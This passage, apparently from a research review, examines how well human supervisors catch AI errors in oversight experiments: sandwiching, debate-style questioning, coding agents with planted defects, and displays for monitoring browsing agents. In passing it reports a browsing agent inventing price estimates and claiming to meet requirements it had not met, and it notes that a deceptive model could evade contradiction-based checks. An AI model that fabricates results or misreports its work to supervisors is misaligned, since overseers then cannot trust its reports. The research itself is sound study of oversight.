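People can also differ in their strategies, and researchers would miss this variety if they only reran a single-strategy scripted demonstrator with different random seeds. When Hou and Eiben asked their 18 participants how they had chosen where to start their demonstrations, nine said they had tried to spread the starting points evenly, two had chosen at random, three had moved from even spacing to random choice, and four had looked for critical positions.

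### Screening, instructions and exclusions

Researchers often screen out careless or incapable participants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers from a group that Prolific had already qualified as experienced in evaluating AI models. It paid them £15 an hour and removed only four for failing attention checks. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* required its operators to have experience as performers, so that they would be comfortable playing the robot.

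Such screening improves the data but narrows the range of supervisor quality that a study covers. Suppose that on a hypothetical platform, a quarter of the workers pick the better of two clips 60% of the time, half do so 75% of the time and the remaining quarter 90%. Researchers give everyone ten test pairs and keep those who get at least eight right. About 17% of the weakest group pass, along with 53% of the middle group and 93% of the best. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, and the weakest group's share of the pool falls from 25% to 8%. A study that recruited 19 people from this pool would typically include only one or two from the weakest group.

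Screening raters is reasonable if the finished system's supervisors will have passed the same test, as when a company screens its own raters. But people who buy a household robot take no test, so a study of screened raters cannot show how the robot will perform with the owners who supervise it worst.

Instructions can also narrow the range. Muslimani and Taylor had 16 people compare clips of an agent learning to swing up and balance a pole. Participants watched examples of good and bad behaviour and did a practice round. The researchers also advised them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both attempts were poor. This would make participants' labels more alike and probably bring them closer to the task's true reward. The results therefore apply to supervisors who receive similar guidance.

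Some exclusions are harmless. When a faulty headset affected four users, *Users and Wizards in Conversations* replaced the operator and all of that operator's users. This is unlikely to have biased the sample, because the fault had nothing to do with anyone's skill. *Meet My Sidekick!* excluded nine of 45 participants because the robot had failed or the participants had made errors in the questionnaires. Removing people for their own errors can leave a more careful group than the one that signed up. If the excluded people supervised anything, a study should report its results both with and without them.

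### Undisclosed AI use by crowd workers

Crowd workers sometimes hand their task to someone else or to a chatbot. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) analysed seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports on 100 researchers who had used crowd workers to write free text. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, and six of those had kept the answers without treating them differently.

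Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use among participants in a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded when participants copied or pasted text. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI.

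On the five-minute version, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, meaning that previous clients had accepted almost all their work. Approval rates are therefore a poor guarantee of quality, though researchers often rely on them. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some workers may have pasted text they had written themselves.

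Other common checks also had limits. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, so removing unusually fast workers would have missed many of them. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant answers or replied "yes" or "no" to open questions. A comprehension question worked better. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest. The suspected AI users may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

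These figures come from surveys with written answers, and a worker has less to gain from using a chatbot when the task is only to pick the better clip by pressing a key. The risk is greater when people judge essays, arguments or chatbot replies. If a worker pastes the material into a language model and submits its answer, the researchers are unknowingly testing the model instead of a person.

This can also make the effective sample smaller. Suspected AI answers were more alike in meaning (average similarity 0.54) than the other answers (0.35). Of the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or that one person held several accounts. The design effect above assumes that different people's labels are independent. If 50 accounts belong to ten people, or all send their questions to the same model, the effective sample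 is much smaller than 50.

### The case for larger and more varied samples

Taylor and colleagues argue that researchers should run many studies with hundreds of participants who differ in age, gender, education, gaming experience and attitudes to AI. One reason is that background can affect how people teach. Some of the team had earlier found a correlation between people's gaming experience and how they flew a drone by remote control.

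Another reason is that most studies, including their own, show only that some form of guidance helps, not when or why. They suggest, for instance, that telling an agent what to do may work best when it has many possible actions, while rewarding or criticising it may suit teachers who can't decide quickly enough. Testing such ideas requires teachers with different abilities.

Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym, free software that lets people teach an agent through a web browser. It starts a server when a participant arrives and shuts it down afterwards, so researchers do not pay for idle machines. The software can also recruit through Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin later found heavy use of AI. Pressing keys while a game is running is harder to delegate to a chatbot than answering a written question, but researchers would still need to check that a person was playing.

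The main objection is practical. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that few machine-learning researchers have much experience with human studies and that gaining it takes time. Ethics review can also delay recruitment. The student study in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* was still waiting for approval when its plan was published, so recruitment had not begun. The laboratory that produced HIPPO Gym has since published Muslimani and Taylor's study with 16 people and the R4 study with eight.

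Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a method works differently for different groups of people. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences in how well their method worked by gender, age, education or computer science background, and took this as encouraging for non-experts. But only three of their 16 participants came from outside computer science, so the study could have missed a large difference.

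Fatigue limits which tasks people can supervise. Muslimani and Taylor chose two tasks that an agent could learn from 40 or 48 comparisons to save participants' time, but a session still lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. With a scripted teacher, they could test nine tasks, including harder ones. Hou and Eiben asked each participant for 60 demonstrations with each of two methods, and for an equal total number of steps with a third. They varied the order of the methods so that tiredness would not consistently disadvantage one method. Their own method took less than half as much of participants' time as either of the other two.

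Researchers can often recruit more people without spending more time overall by asking each person for fewer labels. If preparing a participant takes C seconds and each label takes c seconds, the number of labels per person that gives the most precise average for a given total time is

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With 15 minutes of preparation, ten seconds per label and ρ = 0.1, this is about 28 labels per person. Five people who give 200 labels each take about four hours. In the same time, 12 people could give 28 labels each. Their 336 labels would carry as much information as 91 independent labels, compared with 48 for the 1,000 labels from five people. Recruiting more people and asking each for fewer labels works when researchers want to know how accurate people are or can pool their labels. If each person must train their own agent, they have to give as many labels as the agent needs, so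 the total time grows in proportion to the number of people.

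## Experts and novices as supervisors

Researchers often divide the people they recruit into experts and novices, but they mean different things by "expert". Sometimes an expert is someone with practice at the controls, like the skilled operator in Zhao and colleagues' robot experiment, and sometimes it is someone with a formal qualification. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) recruited 12 social scientists for its expert review, all of whom had completed or were pursuing doctoral training and had more than three years' experience researching people. In other studies, the experts are people who know the subject, such as surgeons answering questions about surgery, or people who are good at catching an AI system's mistakes.

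The same person can be an expert in one sense and a novice in another. A surgeon who has never used a joystick may give a robot poor demonstrations, and one who knows the right procedure may still skim a chatbot's long answer and miss the one sentence that is wrong. Anyone who judges or monitors an AI system needs to catch its mistakes, but CVs don't list that skill, so researchers usually select people by something easier to see. If experts and novices then do equally well with a method, the method may work well even with weaker supervisors, or the researchers may have selected for a kind of expertise that the task doesn't need.

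### Sandwiching

If nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell whether a test of scalable oversight succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of novices and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure in detail and tried a simplified version.

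Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to make the model do the task reliably, without help from experts or their writing. Experts only judge the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check the advice. If it is unsound, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to correct the mistakes of a system that outperforms all experts.

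A non-expert in this design is someone who lacks knowledge or skill that the task requires. Zhou and colleagues, who simulated website users as their non-experts, define the term more broadly. Their non-expert cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result, either because they know too little about software or because they have too little attention to spare, so a tired programmer could also be a non-expert.

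Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which encouraged them to try different strategies but is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

The experiment used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then another 100 without it.

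| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, by about ten points even when the model had the best prompting. Help from the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. These percentages are rough, because the expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the one for QuALITY comes from people with no time limit.

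Bowman and colleagues also left one of the five participants in each group out of the results. Without the model, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other four in each group and above the model's best result. They were removed because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. That reason is fair, but it means that Bowman and colleagues decided who counted as a non-expert partly by looking at the scores. With the two included, unaided participants would have averaged about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

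Only four people per task remain, so the experiment can show that the approach is workable but not how its success varies between people. Help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but when the four participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Credit for what people already knew

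Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study described testing the model by asking for separate facts before asking for an answer, resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asking about each option as a true-or-false question. These habits would be useful in a supervisor if they caused the improvement.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, with less encouraging results. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of being right, and with a 15% drop in a second dataset collected in the same way. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

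Message counts are weak evidence for this on their own, since people would also talk for longer about questions that are hard for everyone. But a short calculation shows how far the simple rule could go. Let k be the share of questions a person knows, and suppose they guess among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy without help is then

k + (1 − k)/4

Setting this equal to 57.2% gives k = 43%. If the person now takes the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model's accuracy a is the same on questions they know and questions they don't, they will score

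k + (1 − k)a = 0.43 + 0.57 × 57.2% ≈ 75.6%

Participants actually scored 75.4%. The close match with the rule's score is partly luck, because the model was probably better on the questions that people also found easy, which would lower that score. Still, participants could have achieved the MMLU result without successfully evaluating any of the model's arguments.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, almost five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that task. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. They probably did some real checking, against evidence that didn't depend on the model's honesty.

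Under the simple rule, people outscore the model by the share of questions that they know and it gets wrong. If their knowledge is unrelated to the model's errors, they catch 43% of those errors, and their lead is k(1 − a), or about 18 points on MMLU. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the lead would be about 4 points. Some of that decline would affect any oversight method, because a better model leaves fewer errors to correct. But a model that has learned most of what ordinary people know will make its remaining errors on questions that they can't answer either, so they will also catch a smaller share of its errors.

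When participants know things the model doesn't, an experiment can make an oversight method look better than it is, because the results partly reflect what the participants already knew. Researchers can check for this by asking participants for an answer before showing them the model's, then calculating how they would have scored if they had deferred to the model whenever they were unsure.

### When people know less than the model

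Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

The first study recruited 192 people through Prolific. The plan was to admit only people with no professional experience in law or medicine and no knowledge of Lojban, but the rule was relaxed because so many people dropped out of the preliminary test. The evidence that participants were novices therefore came from their first guesses, which were right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

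Each person answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. They first guessed, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave a final answer. The instructions recommended the techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants. People's accuracy rose to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

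In the published figures, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but failed to reach the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right. Overall, they lost more right answers than they gained. An oversight method can fail by missing the model's errors or by introducing new ones, and counting only the errors that people caught would have made this one look useful.

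Recchia and colleagues read through the 72 successes and found that in 40 of them, people had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. The rest included slips, one person who already knew the answer and one who broke the rules by looking it up. Looking for contradictions can clearly work, but it depends on the model contradicting itself, so it would not expose a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

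Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant overall. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The possibility of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. People with higher numeracy scores were slightly more accurate (r = 0.25), but numeracy did not predict the results once the researchers controlled for other factors.

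These results are less favourable than those of Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, but a judge there who always deferred to the consultant would have scored only 50%. Recchia and colleagues' model gave its preferred answer, so always deferring to it would have scored 75%. That baseline is much harder to beat, and more realistic for a system that people use because it is usually right.

### More time, more money and the web

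The second study gave supervisors better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had completed a small version of the task and whom a manager or researcher had judged punctual, committed and cooperative. This screened for diligence rather than knowledge of the subjects. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

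Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without the list, and the difference was not significant. The guidance was mediocre, though. Subject experts had judged only about 40% of the points likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

The results differed between two waves of recruitment. In the first wave, of 67 people, the guided group did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second, of 39 people, it scored 75% against 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The pay and instructions also differed between waves. The first wave received $17.50 per question and had to spend any spare time checking further claims in the model's answer. The second could stop when more research seemed pointless, and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.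 The better incentives or the new instructions may have removed the harm, but the second wave was too small to rule out the same two-point loss.

Researching the model's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, and the bonus for accuracy did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more reliable even when the statement has no bearing on whether the conclusion is right.

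A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the scores was 12 percentage points in this group, 6 in the guided group and 4 in the unguided one. If everyone had the same 73% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the people working without AI seem to have differed in research skill. Those who saw the model's answers had more similar scores because they tended to accept the same answers, right or wrong.

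When scores barely vary with the supervisor, the arrangement may be robust to supervisor quality, or supervisors may contribute very little. Among the 106 freelancers, it made little difference who supervised, which fits either explanation. The comparison with the ten others raises the possibility that seeing the model's answer first held the best researchers back, but it is only suggestive, because the ten were recruited separately and not randomly assigned.

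Recchia and colleagues asked the freelancers whether they had worked or studied in medicine or law, or had learned an artificial language, and none of these had a significant effect on how well they did. This is weak evidence that domain knowledge doesn't help. Only 16 people in the whole study, including the group without AI, reported experience in medicine, ten in law and three with an artificial language. The analysis also tested the effect of each kind of experience on all the questions together, so a doctor who did much better on surgery but no better on law or Lojban would have raised the average only slightly. A fairer test would compare doctors with non-doctors on the surgery questions alone.

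The researchers tried to pass on the skill of the best performers by training GPT-4o on 72 records of how the top two had done their research, but the trained model's research did not improve its answers.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

Researchers can measure how well human supervisors catch an AI agent's mistakes by planting a known error in its work and counting how many supervisors find it. The agent's work must sometimes be correct as well, or a supervisor who rejected everything would appear to be perfect.

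Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible failure, which failed an automatic check and was explained in a comment. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. For example, a program meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

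Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because they could not hand in the code until it passed the check. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). When they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence was almost as high for the defects they missed as for those they fixed, so asking these supervisors how sure they were would not have identified the bad code.

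In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required check, for example by testing the code themselves or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But much of this could not have revealed the defect. Rerunning the example from the instructions would not expose the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 40 cases, people tested something connected with the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what it meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed the other two defects in other ways.

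Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was significant (p = 0.041), but the beginner and advanced groups were small. The six beginners fixed two of 12 defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed eight of 14. Experience of using AI agents had no detectable effect. Someone who delegates a lot of programming may become quicker at delegating without learning to devise a test that would prove the agent wrong.

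Detection also rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and at least one concluded that the questions might contain traps. The increase is about as large as the difference between beginners and intermediate programmers, so supervisory skill in this experiment depended on recent experience as well as prior knowledge.

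The effect may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The size of this drop is very uncertain, because those 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks' success rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

The 39% rate likewise depends on which defects the researchers chose and how often they planted them, so it is not a general rate at which people catch an agent's errors. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which would make most people suspicious. People might check less in ordinary work with a reliable agent, but they might check more when the code matters, as one participant said they would.

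*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why planted errors could mislead. It argues that training an AI system to win human approval will tend to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which the reviewer catches 20%, or 55% overall. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the reviewer catches it, 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones will remain, and the reviewer will catch only 28% of them.

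Bowkis and colleagues offer this as an argument, not an experimental result. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make. So researchers who plant errors that a human programmer might make could overestimate how well people will supervise a system trained on their approval.

### A clearer display and a false sense of security

If people miss errors because an agent's records are long and tedious, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that explored this with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

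In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The agent often made up an estimate when it couldn't find the price for a child, and only half of the people affected noticed. None of those who noticed got the right figure.

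The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three displays, so the displays may not have caused the differences in these rates. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An overview of the plan hides errors in individual steps, which can occur even when the plan is sensible.

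For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots and web pages. They compared it with a version of the original display. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
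| Confidence (out of 7) when they caught an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence (out of 7) when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point improvement in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They did better overall with the new display only because they had rejected two right answers with the original. The new display therefore did not help them catch more errors, although it may have helped them catch errors faster.

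Participants also became more confident, especially when they had missed an error. The display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent claimed to have met, whether or not it had, and the researchers suspect these ticks contributed. With only 12 participants, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in speed includes no effect, and the interval for the change in confidence when participants missed an error barely excludes it. Even so, satisfaction and speed were poor guides to whether this display improved oversight. All the participants had some experience with agents, so the study cannot show whether novices would benefit more than experts or be more easily reassured.

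### What experienced developers check

Dissanayake and colleagues gave people small tasks in a laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 professional developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents in their own work. Thirteen of the developers had been programming for at least seven years, and 12 worked at the same technology company as the researchers.

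The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must not take, and worked out a plan with it. They also broke large jobs into smaller ones to make them easier to check. Once the agent started, they rarely watched it work and put most of their effort into reviewing the result. An experiment that measures only whether people catch errors in finished work would miss the errors that this preparation prevents.

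The developers also described taking shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or glanced over the output for anything odd. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although code with a silent defect can pass its tests. Others trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and said the lines "looked legit".

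Such shortcuts can be sensible, since checking everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. One developer who worked on part of a larger system still read and approved every line, while another let the agent run freely on prototypes. But developers who trust an agent with unfamiliar code are checking least where their own knowledge is weakest. A developer with ten years' experience may therefore supervise like an expert or a novice, depending on the code.

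Interviews cannot show how many errors developers miss with these habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues selected developers who described themselves as at least somewhat experienced with agents, and did not test how well they supervised. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, so their habits may not suit agents that work alone for hours.

### When expertise helped

Supervisors did best when they had evidence that didn't come from the system they were checking. Bowman and colleagues' two high scorers could answer most of the questions themselves, and their other readers could look up quotations in the story. The programmers who caught silent defects mostly devised their own tests. Two of the people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI did better than everyone who saw the AI's answers. In each case, the useful expertise was knowing the subject or how to investigate it.

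Familiarity with AI tools did not help in the one study that tested it. There is even less evidence on qualifications. Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from professional experience, but their analysis could easily have missed one. The studies of browser agents and professional developers included no novices to compare with their experienced participants.

Only some of these experiments measured how well people did without the model's help. Bowman and colleagues had unaided scores on the same kind of question, and Recchia and colleagues had each person's first guesses. Dissanayake and colleagues confirmed that every participant could do a very simple programming task, but relied on self-ratings to separate beginners from advanced programmers. Those self-ratings predicted performance, but participants' confidence in particular solutions did not. The other studies used "expert" to describe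 a person's job, training or habits, and assumed how well that person could catch an AI system's mistakes.

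## What the evidence for a robustness claim can show

In an experiment with people, Wu, Huang and colleagues tested Hug-DRL, a method in which a person helps a simulated car learn to change lanes and overtake. Their data suggest that the method needs expert supervisors, but they concluded that it does not. They drew this conclusion in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) and repeated it in the journal version, *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2022). Together, the two versions give enough detail to check the claim.

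In the experiments, a person sat at a steering wheel and watched the agent drive. The person took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the agent got it back once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. An episode ended when the car crashed or reached the finishing line, and each agent trained for 500 episodes.

### Imitating only the better actions

Hug-DRL's protection against poor supervisors is a rule about when to imitate them. The agent's policy chooses the steering angle, and its value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. When the person has taken over, the agent compares the value of the person's action with the value of the action it would have chosen itself. In the journal version, the weight it gives to imitating the person is

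w = λ^k × (max[exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_agent)), 1] − 1)

where k is the number of the episode and λ is slightly less than 1. If the value function rates the person's action one unit higher, the part in brackets is 1.72. If it rates the action 0.1 higher, the figure is only 0.11. If it rates the action lower than the agent's own, the weight is zero and the agent does not imitate the person at all. The factor λ^k makes the agent rely less on people as it improves. At λ = 0.99, for example, the weight would fall to 37% of its initial level after 100 episodes.

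This could help when the supervisor is unskilled. If someone swerves towards the edge of the road in a panic, a method that imitates every human action with the same weight would learn to swerve too. Hug-DRL would ignore the swerve, but only if its value function had already learned that the edge of the road is dangerous.

That condition is least likely to hold at the start of training, when the value function has been trained on little driving and λ^k gives imitation its greatest weight. A poor value function can rate bad actions too high and good ones too low. Wu and colleagues blame the second problem for a rival method's poor results in improving an agent that could already drive. They write that the person's action was usually better than the agent's, but the value function did not rate it correctly until it had trained further.

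The rule also applies only to imitation. A bad human action still steers the car, and the agent still stores it to train the value function. The agent can learn from the low reward that follows, but it has used part of its training on a situation a better supervisor would have avoided.

The preprint gives a slightly different formula, which uses the largest gap in value among all stored actions. Taken literally, this formula would give every human action the same weight, whether good or bad. This may be a notation error, but the results for skilled and unskilled supervisors did not change between the two versions, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

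### Practised and untrained supervisors

Twenty of the 40 participants took part in the comparisons of skill. Ten had practised on the simulator for 30 minutes, and ten had no practice. Everyone could intervene throughout training. The table gives the average reward per step during training, with standard deviations in brackets. Higher rewards (closer to zero, or above it) are better. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.

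| Part of training | Practised | Untrained | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | −0.21 (0.14) | −0.48 (0.17) | 1.7 |
| While the person drove | −0.03 (0.41) | −0.46 (0.42) | 1.0 |
| While the agent drove | −0.26 (0.18) | −0.49 (0.18) | 1.3 |

Wu and colleagues call the overall difference slight. They report that it was not significant (p = 0.11) and conclude that the method has no specific requirement for skill, experience or qualifications.

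A difference of 1.7 standard deviations is very large. The pooled standard deviation is √[(0.14² + 0.17²)/2] ≈ 0.156, so with ten people per group the standard error of the difference is 0.156 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.27 runs from about 0.12 to 0.42, which excludes zero. An ordinary t-test on these figures would give p ≈ 0.001.

Wu and colleagues got the published value from a different test, the Kruskal-Wallis test, which replaces each result with its rank from lowest to highest. They included ten runs of the standard algorithm with no human supervisor. The average ranks among the 30 runs, calculated from the preprint's supplement, were 24.4 for practised supervisors, 16.6 for untrained ones and 5.5 for no supervisor. An average of 5.5 means the ten unsupervised runs ranked lowest.

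Including the unsupervised runs weakened the evidence that practised and untrained supervisors differ. The gap between their average ranks is 7.8 places with or without those runs. But the test compares that gap with how much the group averages would vary if all the ranks were shuffled at random, and they would vary more with 30 runs than with 20. The gap is 2.9 standard errors with 20 runs but only 2.0 with 30. The latter gives p ≈ 0.05, which the usual correction for comparing three pairs of groups raises to roughly the published 0.11.

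A rank test on the two supervised groups alone gives p ≈ 0.002, which stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by three, a strict correction for the three comparisons. The ranks also show that the practised supervisor's agent earned more reward in 89 of the 100 possible pairings of a practised supervisor with an untrained one. The experiment therefore found a large difference, which was missed because of the choice of test.

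### What else differed between the groups

Besides their extra half-hour of practice, all ten people in the practised group had already supervised agents in an earlier experiment, using Hug-DRL and two rival methods. All ten also had driving licences, while only five of the untrained group did. Wu and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. The difference in reward may therefore come from practice on the simulator, experience of supervising agents, experience of real driving or some mixture of these.

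This makes the experiment a poor measure of what 30 minutes of practice achieves. The result still counts against Wu and colleagues' conclusion that none of these kinds of expertise was required, because a group that had more of all of them did much better.

A more serious problem is that the reward for all of training includes the stretches when the person was driving, about a quarter of the steps in the practised group. In those stretches, it measures how well the person drives, regardless of what the agent has learned. The reward from the stretches the agent drove is a better measure, and the gap there was still 0.23, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.40. Wu and colleagues report p = 0.28 for this comparison, again from the three-group test. A test of the two supervised groups alone, using the same ranks, gives p ≈ 0.02.

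Even those stretches are an imperfect guide to how the finished agent will perform. Wu and colleagues later tested agents, without human help, in five driving scenarios that the agents had not trained on. Agents trained with the two rival human-guided methods had earned more reward during training than agents with no supervisor, but in the new scenarios they succeeded only 65.3% and 76.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the unsupervised agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions caused this. Hug-DRL's agent succeeded every time, but the results are grouped by method, so they do not show whether agents with untrained supervisors did as well as those with practised ones.

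### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Wu and colleagues also compared the five untrained participants who had driving licences with the five who did not. They found no significant difference in reward and took this as further evidence that the method doesn't need qualified supervisors. Neither version of the paper gives the averages or a p-value for this comparison in its text.

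A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A high p-value means that chance could easily explain the result, but a small experiment can produce a high p-value even when the real difference is large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that p = 0.30 may mean only that the study was too small.

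The experiment's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. The table shows how large the real difference must be for a t-test at the usual 5% level to have 80% power.

| People per group | Smallest difference found with 80% power (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

The comparison of licences could reliably detect only a difference as large as 2 standard deviations, at which a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the other about 92% of the time. An improvement of one standard deviation from having a licence would matter a great deal in practice, but a study with five people per group would miss it about 70% of the time.

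Wide error margins can make a method look robust in the same way. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2021) used rules written by a person to set the starting values of an agent's neural network. To imitate mistakes in the rules, they reversed the sign of a random share of these values. On a spacecraft-landing task, the average score fell from 86 ± 33 with the original rules to 50 ± 22 with about 5% of the values reversed, and to 45 ± 22 with 10% or 15% reversed. Agents that started from random values scored 55 ± 19.

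Silva and Gombolay conclude that their method is robust to imperfect rules on the landing task and on a simpler one, balancing a pole on a cart. On the landing task, however, the average fell by more than 40%, to slightly below that of agents given no human rules. The margins are wide enough that the real drop could be much smaller or much larger.

### Testing for equivalence

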